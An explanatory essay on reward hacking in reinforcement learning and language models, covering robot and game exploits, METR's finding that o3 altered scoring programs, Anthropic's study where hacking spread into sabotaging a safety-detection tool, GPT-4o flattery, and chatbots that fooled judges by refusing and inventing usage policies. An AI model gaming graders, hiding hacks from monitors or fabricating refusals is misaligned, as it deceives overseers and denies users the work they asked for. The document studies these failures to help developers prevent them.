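Fixing a reward function often takes one line, but the fix changes which policy gets the most reward, so the team has to train and check the agent again. DeepMind (2020) described a robot from a 2017 study by Popov and colleagues that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block, so it learned to turn the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

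If both blocks are 4 centimetres tall, stacking and flipping earn the same reward of 4 points, because each leaves the bottom face 4 centimetres above the table. If a half-trained robot succeeds at flipping in half its attempts and at stacking in one attempt in a hundred, flipping earns an average of 2 points per attempt and stacking earns 0.04, so training reinforces flipping.

The designer might now require the block to be the right way up. Flipping the block would then earn no reward, but tossing it into the air still could, because a block in flight is high and nothing is touching it. The designer also has to decide whether to continue training the old policy or start again. A robot that has learned to flip the block may rarely try to lift it, so continuing can take longer.

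Real projects have gone through several such rounds. An earlier StarCraft reward gave agents credit for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Instead of killing these units, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents found the built-in player after the researchers patched this exploit.

Baker and colleagues encountered a longer series of exploits in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. The agents then developed strategies the researchers wanted, such as barricading doors, but they also exploited errors in the simulated physics to ride on top of boxes and push ramps out through the boundary walls.

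Changing the environment can be an easier way to patch an exploit than changing the reward. In StarCraft, the researchers removed the exploit by changing the program so that the built-in player could not take over. A penalty for leaving the area would have needed a weight, which the designer would have had to balance against the rest of the reward. Potential-based shaping does not work as a patch because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a hack that ranked first would still rank first.

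The extra cost depends mainly on the training runs. If each run cost about $15,000, like the estimate for Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation model, a team that found a new flaw after each of the first four runs would spend $75,000 on five runs, not counting staff time. Catching the flaws early in each run would save much of this. Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing new images. He could see where it was stuck, and raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem.

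### When a better agent arrives

Pan and colleagues showed that larger agents can exploit flaws that smaller ones never find, so a team that improves its agent has to check old rewards again, even if nobody has edited them. In one standard task in the game NetHack, for example, an agent has to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an additional reward for whatever a language model judged to be progress. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far above any earlier result, but it did this by staying on the first level, eating something that made it hallucinate, and waiting until a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success did not distinguish the monster from the real Oracle, and earlier agents had not explored the game well enough to expose this flaw.

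Extra skill can also make an agent less likely to hack. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, starting from a model that had learned by imitating videos of people playing. The agents found a glitch that put an item they had not made in their inventory. The reward counted the item, but the agents could not use it to make anything else, so they never progressed. Agents that started from a model of only the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck this way. The researchers thought this was because these agents were already good at making basic tools, and real tools led to larger rewards later. An agent that can do the task properly has less to gain from a shortcut, as long as finishing the task earns more reward than the shortcut does.

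### Language models that exploit their graders

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where automatic tests often supply the reward. The US standards agency NIST has noted that this has brought reward hacking into the training of leading models.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) measured how often o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, engaged in reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave the model two collections of tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually did so in every run. It altered the scoring program, found the answer that the program used for checking, or exploited other gaps in the setup. METR suggested that reward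 hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

These runs were tests, so the model received no reward for cheating. METR treated the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced.

o3 planned hacks even when it could tell that they went against the user's intention. After it had planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, adding an instruction to solve it as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledged that this scenario was somewhat contrived, and the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. Even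 so, a designer should not expect an instruction in the prompt to stop a model from exploiting a faulty grader.

METR's search for hacks shows how much work a second measure takes. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs. They found hacks in three groups of tasks, so they read every run on those tasks and found many more, because most failed hacks do not produce a high score. This approach does not work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail. METR instead had another language model flag suspicious runs, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand because most were false alarms.

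To see how much each method missed, METR compared them on the same runs of an earlier model. Both methods found two hacks, the language model alone found two more, and the high scores alone revealed another. If the methods' mistakes were independent, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 hacks, compared with the five they found together. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total would be higher if some hacks were hard for both methods to notice.

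Reading a random sample would be even less efficient. With a hacking rate of 0.7%, a team that read 100 runs would have about a 50% chance of seeing no hacks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need to read 427 runs, which would take 142 hours at 20 minutes a run.

Automatic checks work better when the hacks are obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. A language model judging the solutions was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly. METR's harder cases often required someone who knew the task and could read the code closely enough to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat.

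A researcher can avoid this difficulty by setting tasks that can only be passed by hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, so correct programs fail and the pass rate directly measures hacking. This works for studying how models learn to hack, but not for training them to write correct programs.

### Habits that spread beyond the task

Until recently, the main harm from an undetected hack was an agent that did its task badly. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that for language models the harm can extend beyond the task. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. Once the model began to hack successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six of the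 study's tests. They did not rise in a comparison run where the training discouraged hacking.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked a model to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. After they tried to correct it with RLHF, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so a developer who tested only its conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

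The documents had taught the model about hacking in advance, so the study does not show how often a model would discover hacks by itself. It is better evidence of what can happen once hacking is rewarded. A loophole in one set of programming tasks can then cause problems for people who never use those tasks.

Since blocking every loophole is difficult, Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. This largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Strict instructions against hacking made it worse, plausibly because rewarding a model for hacking after telling it not to also rewards disobedience. Permitting hacking takes almost no effort, but the model still learns to hack instead of doing the intended work.

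The result may depend on giving permission in the instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether a model can learn the same idea beforehand, from about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect the model against wider misbehaviour when it later learned to hack. As a control, the researchers trained other models on the same tasks with all known loopholes closed.

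### An added signal in GPT-4o

Reward hacking in a chatbot can look like politeness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

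An invented example shows how an added reward can do this without any change to the existing one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The order reverses at a weight of one third. Both rewards may be reasonable, and a team that tested each separately would find nothing wrong.

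OpenAI had measures other than the reward. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. But the trial was a poor check on the new reward, which measured something close to whether users like a model. Expert testers provided a check that worked, as some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the model.

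### Gray Swan's comparison of models

By late 2026, some of the leading models seldom hacked in tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December that includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gave these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
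| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose parameters anyone can download, were among the worst, although UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that Grok and Gemini Flash did worse.

Some of the most capable models had the lowest hacking rates, which is good evidence that making models more capable does not inevitably lead to frequent hacking. The results do not show how the developers achieved these low rates. They may have closed loopholes in their training tasks, penalised hacking when they caught it, or trained the models more heavily to follow instructions. Developers also differ in many other ways, so comparing their finished models cannot isolate the effect of any one method.

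The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. The highest rate in the table is about 80 times the lowest, but METR found that a single model's rate differed 43-fold between two sets of tasks. In Thaman's test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates for 13 models ranged only from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to show that a model rarely hacks. Even if a model hacked in none of them, and they were a random sample of the situations it will meet, it could still be prone to hacking in up to 11% of those situations, at the 95% confidence level.

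A low rate could also mean that a model has learned what evaluators look for. Researchers at OpenAI use the term *reward-seeking* for a model that infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Such a model might avoid hacking when the grader seems likely to notice. Gray Swan's rates don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra does this, but the commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and often lost track of what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, and it concerns subtler behaviour than a pass-or-fail scenario is likely to capture.

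Developers seem able to greatly reduce the kinds of reward hacking they can recognise, but the evidence is much weaker for kinds that nobody has thought to test for.

### What the remedies cost

With the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

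Take the meaningless reply from the previous section, which the original policy gives once in 10,000 answers and the reward model wrongly scores at 10. If every other answer scores 4, training changes its frequency as follows:

| β | Frequency of the meaningless reply after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |

The penalty needs almost no extra computation or labelling, but it also limits real improvement, because it applies equally whether a high reward comes from a flaw in the reward model or from a better reply. If the rare reply deserved its 10 points, a β of 1 would still hold it to 3.9%. The designer also has to choose β without knowing how large the reward model's errors are. Kwa and colleagues proved that no β is safe if rare errors can be large enough.

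In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty changed the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early. But to know when to stop, a developer needs a second measure that shows when the intended objective has begun to fall. For example, the developer could ask people to compare each new version of a chatbot with the last. If people prefer one version 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Checking ten versions would take 7,800 comparisons, which would cost $10,000 to $12,000 at the price that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for conversational preferences. That is much less than the cost of training a large model. But if an expert needs 20 minutes to read each attempt by an agent, the same number of comparisons would take at least 5,200 hours.

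Another approach is to train several reward models and average their scores. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k models has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging removes only the part of the error that the models do not share. In the earlier example, the best of 100 answers had an average value of 1.77 when chosen by one imperfect reward and 2.51 when chosen by a perfect one. Five reward models would give:

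| Correlation between the models' errors | Average value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 |

Five reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share many errors. If none of the labelled answers are padded, for example, all five may overrate padding. The developer also pays to train all five and to run each one on every answer, so scoring takes five times the computation of a single model. Giving each model its own labels would make their errors less alike, but would also multiply the cost of labelling.

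A developer can subtract a multiple of the spread in the models' scores from their average, so that an answer scores well only if the models consistently rate it highly. Suppose five models all give one answer 6 points, and give another 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2. Both average 6, but the second answer's scores have a standard deviation of 3.3, and subtracting that leaves it with 2.7. Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious for a similar reason when it meets conditions that its designer did not consider. Subtracting the spread does not correct errors that all the models share, and it also lowers the scores of good answers that are merely unusual. The cautious scoring that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested had a similar tradeoff, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness but about half as many errors on jailbreaks.

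For programming tasks, a developer can close the loopholes in the grader, but this takes expert time for every task. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks and pays an expert to spend half an hour looking for loopholes in each. At $111 an hour, the average that Mercor reported paying, the review costs $55,500. If 2% of the tasks have a loophole and the expert finds four in five, four tasks will still have one, and the agent will attempt those tasks many times.

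Automatic auditing could make such reviews cheaper. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues identified eight recurring patterns in the flaws behind past hacks of tests used to compare AI agents. They turned these patterns into a checklist for designers and built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for possible exploits in a test before anyone relies on it. Developers have to repeat such audits because current agents can miss exploits that later agents will find, but they may not have enough time or computation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that the computation needed for large security tests is becoming prohibitively expensive. Those tests are of finished models, but training tasks also have to keep up with what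 the models can do.

It may seem cheaper to leave the loopholes open and penalise the agent whenever a monitor catches it. METR warned that this also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose that a successful hack earns 1 point if nobody notices and −1 if the monitor catches it:

| Behaviour | Chance that the monitor catches it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that succeeds half the time | – | 0.5 |
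| Obvious hack | 90% | −0.8 |
| Subtle hack | 10% | 0.8 |

Training on this reward would eliminate the obvious hacks and reinforce the subtle ones. The developer would see fewer detected hacks and might conclude that the penalty had worked. METR recommended using the monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring function, which takes more work but does not reward the agent for hiding its exploits. It also cited evidence that heavy training against a monitor tends to produce models that evade it.

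When reward hacking comes from errors in a learned reward model, the developer can collect new labels on the hacked answers. These labels correct the reward model in the situations that training has made common, but only if labellers answer the right question. A team at OpenAI trained a language model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Asking people which of two endings was more positive might have produced more votes for weddings. The team would have had to change the objective and collect a different dataset, by asking which ending made the better story.

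People also have to be able to recognise the hack. If a programmer takes 20 minutes to decide whether a solution is a cheat, each label costs $37 at Mercor's average rate, over 20 times as much as a preference between two chatbot replies. A thousand of these labels cost $37,000. The reward model most needs labels for the most convincing hacks, and those cost the most because they take longest to judge.

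## Language models as a cheaper source of reward

A language model can grade an agent's behaviour for about a cent. If its grades are good enough, designers could stop tuning weights by hand and buying hundreds of thousands of labels. Kwon and colleagues made an early case for this in 2023. Since then, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions, to choose between answers, and to mark answers against checklists. These methods save money, but a policy can learn to exploit the rewards they produce, as it can any other reward.

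### A prompt in place of a reward function

Kwon and colleagues built each prompt from a description of the task, the user's objective, a text record of what the agent did, and a question asking whether this behaviour met the objective. The user could state the objective in a phrase or show it through examples marked "yes" or "no". GPT-3 answered the question, and a small program turned "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0. If the answer contained neither word, the program skipped the episode.

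They tried this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, the agent accepts or rejects another player's proposal for splitting some money. In the matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose between two actions, and the user names a goal such as the largest total payoff. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargains over books, hats and balls in a style the user wants, such as stubborn or versatile. The researchers wrote an exact rule for each objective and used it to measure how often the trained agents met it:

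| Task | User's part of the prompt | Agents trained on a comparison reward | Agents trained on the language model's reward | Agents trained on the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Labelled proposals | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | The goal in words | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | Three labelled negotiations with explanations | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the matrix games, the comparison reward came from the same language model, given no stated goal. In the other two tasks, it came from a small neural network trained on the user's examples. The DealOrNoDeal result is the most impressive because agents trained on three examples did almost as well as agents trained on the exact rule.

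But the small network was a weak baseline. It started with no knowledge of negotiation, had only three examples, and could not use the explanations. For the versatile style, it output "no" 96% of the time, so agents almost never received a reward. In the Ultimatum Game, ten labelled examples were enough for the small network to match the language model. The language model needed only one example with an explanation, but removing the explanation cut its labelling accuracy by about 32%. Much of the reduction in labelled examples therefore came from letting users explain why a behaviour was good, which a comparison label cannot record.

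The network needed hundreds of extra labels in DealOrNoDeal, and 500 would cost $650 to $775 at Banerjee and colleagues' price for a conversational preference. A company could easily pay that for one objective but not for each of a million users, and few users would label 500 negotiations themselves. The method therefore saves the most when every user wants something different.

Only a small pilot study tested real people's objectives. Ten users each chose a negotiating style, picked three example negotiations, and explained whether each one showed that style. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with "yes" and "no" swapped. Users rated the first agent 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style and the second 1.56. This shows that the prompts conveyed which direction the users wanted. But it is easy to outscore an agent trained to do the opposite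 of what users asked, so a comparison with an ordinary negotiator, or with one trained on a hand-written reward, would have been more informative.

Writing the prompt is also a form of reward design. For the stubborn negotiating style, the language model labelled 97% of negotiations correctly with the original prompt, 91% when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, and 79% when they changed or removed the explanations. Someone also had to write a program for each task to turn the agent's behaviour into text.

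Other tasks need more preparation. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used pretrained models to reward a simulated car according to how little its situation resembled a written description of a collision. The researchers described a collision because they considered "drive safely" too vague, as there are endless ways to do that. The simulator drew cars as coloured rectangles, which the models had probably seldom seen in training. For the rewards based on images and video, the researchers therefore substituted realistic pictures of cars, removed the background, and changed the phrase to "White car collides with a blue car." This method avoided the need to choose a collision penalty, but the researchers still had to work out what the models could recognise.

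### Models that write the reward function

Asking a large model to grade every step is too slow and expensive for robot simulators, which run thousands of copies of a task at once. A model can instead write the reward function as ordinary code, which takes very little compute to run. In Eureka, published in 2023, a language model proposes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using statistics on how much reward each term produced.

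These statistics do not show what the robot did. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package, keeps contact with it and pushes it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package to the target instead. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a model that can interpret video. It divides the instruction into subtasks, examines video of the trained robot, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system then rewrites the subtasks and the code.

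In one round, the robot pushed the package with its torso instead of its hands. The system responded by multiplying the reward for forward motion by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

A robot with only one hand on the package has an average contact of 0.5 but a minimum of 0, so it gets no reward for pushing. A human designer might well make the same correction after watching the robot.

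Lee and colleagues compared the two systems with the reward functions that experts had written for the benchmarks. Success means reaching the goal, and alignment measures how well the behaviour followed the instruction:

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
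| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The success rates are good evidence that language models can save reward designers a lot of work, since each benchmark measures success with a fixed test. However, the experts' rewards may have been at a disadvantage, because Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned for one training algorithm often does poorly with another. The alignment scores are weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 assigned them from videos, which is also how the Reward Design Agent used GPT-5 to select rewards. If both models miss the same fault, the system will look better than it is. Human ratings of a sample of the videos would have tested for this.

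The system saves expert time but uses more computation, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. A humanoid task took five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 runs of 10 million steps each. Using fewer candidates per round lowered the average success rate on two representative tasks from 100% with eight to 51% with two and 20% with one. The method also needs a simulator, since few teams could do 40 training runs with real robots and packages. People still have to write the instructions, as Lee and colleagues did for the humanoid tasks, and if a user forgets to ask for gentle pushing, the robot may still throw the package.

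### Models that label preferences

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the people who compare answers with a language model, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. *Constitutional AI*, an early version from 2022, uses a fixed set of written principles to guide the training. Developers can fit a reward model to the language model's labels or use the language model's scores directly as the reward.

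Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic preference at one to two cents, about a hundredth of the price of a human one. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) estimated rather than measured a similar cost of about one cent for GPT-5.4 to judge a text of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments). At one to two cents each, 1.4 million comparisons, the number in Meta's dataset, would cost $14,000 to $28,000 instead of about $2 million.

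However, the labels are only as good as the judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, pointed out that a reward built this way approximates another model's approximation of human values and shares that model's blind spots. Collecting more labels from the same judge will not correct those.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when chatbots train against such judges. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained chatbots against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

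Chatbots trained against judges that answered immediately showed the usual over-optimisation, as their scores from the judge rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, fell. Chatbots trained against reasoning judges got very high scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these chatbots had learned to deceive both. A chatbot would refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. This worked even though the researchers had already added a rule and other safeguards to gpt-oss-120b's prompt to prevent answers that aimed only at a high score.

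The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, a chatbot with only 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several stronger models. A second AI judge is therefore not always an independent check. Reading even 20 answers would have exposed the problem, because a person who asks for a poem and gets a refusal notices immediately. AI labels can replace most human labels, but without any human checks, a developer may not find out that training has failed.

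Reasoning judges also need a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each chatbot and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, the judge alone would cost about $7,700 per training run. That is much less than a large human dataset costs, but the developer pays it again for every run.

### Automatic checks and rubrics

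For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a judge, by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. This is the cheapest kind of reward once someone has written the tests, but it covers only what the tests measure. Coding models have exploited gaps in their tests, and a maths checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward for a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

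Medical advice and scientific explanations have no such check, so developers often use a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for a particular question. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor within a day, 3 for naming two warning signs and 2 for clear language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 0.7. Like the rules that Mu and colleagues used for safety, a rubric lets a developer see and edit what the reward counts.

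Writing rubrics can be as expensive as labelling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. If doctors spent 15 minutes writing each rubric at $110 an hour, the lowest rate Mercor advertised for them, the rubrics would cost about $344,000. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a collection of rubrics generated by language models.

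They then tested how much the judge's quality matters. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria before training, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. During training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend.

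The panel can also be wrong, but its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. A separate medical test, HealthBench, also supported the result: the model trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the other model kept improving.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. In the invented rubric, for example, a judge might award all 3 points for a single warning sign. A better, more expensive judge makes fewer of these errors, but two judges may still make the same one.

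### When the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect judge would not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel's models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they rated the original model's answers better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

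The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on correctness or things it should avoid. Listing useful facts is much easier than listing every way an answer can be wrong or long-winded, so an agent can get more reward by adding material. Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness or things to avoid, so expert authors reduce this imbalance but don't remove it.

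The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training setup only once. The panel's overall judgement is harder to dismiss as a quirk of AI judges, because such judges tend to favour long answers and this panel preferred the shorter ones.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence between two judges' scores during training. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it on new questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

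Price explains why developers do not simply train with the better judge. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better judge. If grading an answer takes 3,000 input and 500 output tokens, a million grades cost $750 with GPT-4o-mini and $16,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both cost far less than a million human labels, so a well-funded developer could choose the better judge, but teams that run many experiments will be tempted to use the cheaper one.

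Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. They mark every answer to the same question on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair. The method works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. A second version therefore drops similar criteria as a group.

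Late in training, ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. This costs almost nothing, but it only slows the decline. The science run that used all the criteria had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have worked better. A developer would need the stronger judge, or people, to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores.

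*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing model-written rubrics before training starts, arguing that existing remedies act during training and leave the rubrics' defects in place.

### Which flaws a policy finds

It is hard to tell from an ordinary training run which flaw in a judge caused a problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws. They added four separate bonuses of 0.5 to the reward, for answers that contained certain words, contained a blessing, praised themselves or used a particular format. They tested each bonus on a medical task and an instruction-following task, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases.

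Training on a flawed reward could leave the model worse than before. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Exploitation also began much later for some flaws than for others. On the instruction task, it began around step 116 for the favoured words but only around step 478 for self-praise. The behaviours that appeared early tended to be those that already occurred in good answers, so training reinforced them along with the good work. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but the delays show that a judge with no sign of exploitation at step 300 can still be exploited later.

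Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first exploit before training. They studied judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so the researchers multiplied the two rates:

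exposure = answers per step × chance of producing the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

If the policy samples 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2 accepted answers per step. A trick that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should learn the first trick sooner, although the second reveals a more serious flaw in the judge.

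Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure spread first, while the trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. They exploited a related judge, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one.

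Every exploit occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question and measures its advantage in standard deviations above the group's average reward. A trick has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer of the eight, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six. Fooling the judge therefore brings the largest advantage on problems the policy cannot solve, which are also the ones developers most want it to learn.

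These results do not show how often exploitation would happen naturally. The original policy produced one of the 14 types of trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks in its earlier training. Without the planted tricks, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The predictions still held in six further runs in which planted tricks made up less than 4% of the earlier training data.

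The audit is cheap, since testing 14 tricks on 471 problems takes about 6,600 judgements, or about $66 at a cent each. But it covers only tricks that someone has thought to list, so it would probably have missed the invented usage policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b.

### Whether a prompt is enough for new users

Prompts have an advantage when new users care about something the old reward does not measure. For example, if they want the salary agent to be formal, a sentence in the prompt may be enough, because a language model can already recognize formal writing to some extent.

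A written description is less useful for deciding how much each thing matters. A user who writes "be formal, but don't give up much money for it" has not said how much money they would give up. The yes-or-no reward that Kwon and colleagues used could not express a trade-off such as £333 of salary for each counter-offer, which they listed as a limitation. A few comparisons would establish that number better than a longer description.

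The method also depends on the language model knowing what a description implies for the people who wrote it, and the evidence from real users is discouraging. In the test by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, giving GPT-4o a participant's profile closed only about a third of the gap between guessing that person's favourite conversation and choosing it as consistently as the person did. Kwon and colleagues' users may have been easier to satisfy because they chose styles that are simple to name and explained their examples.

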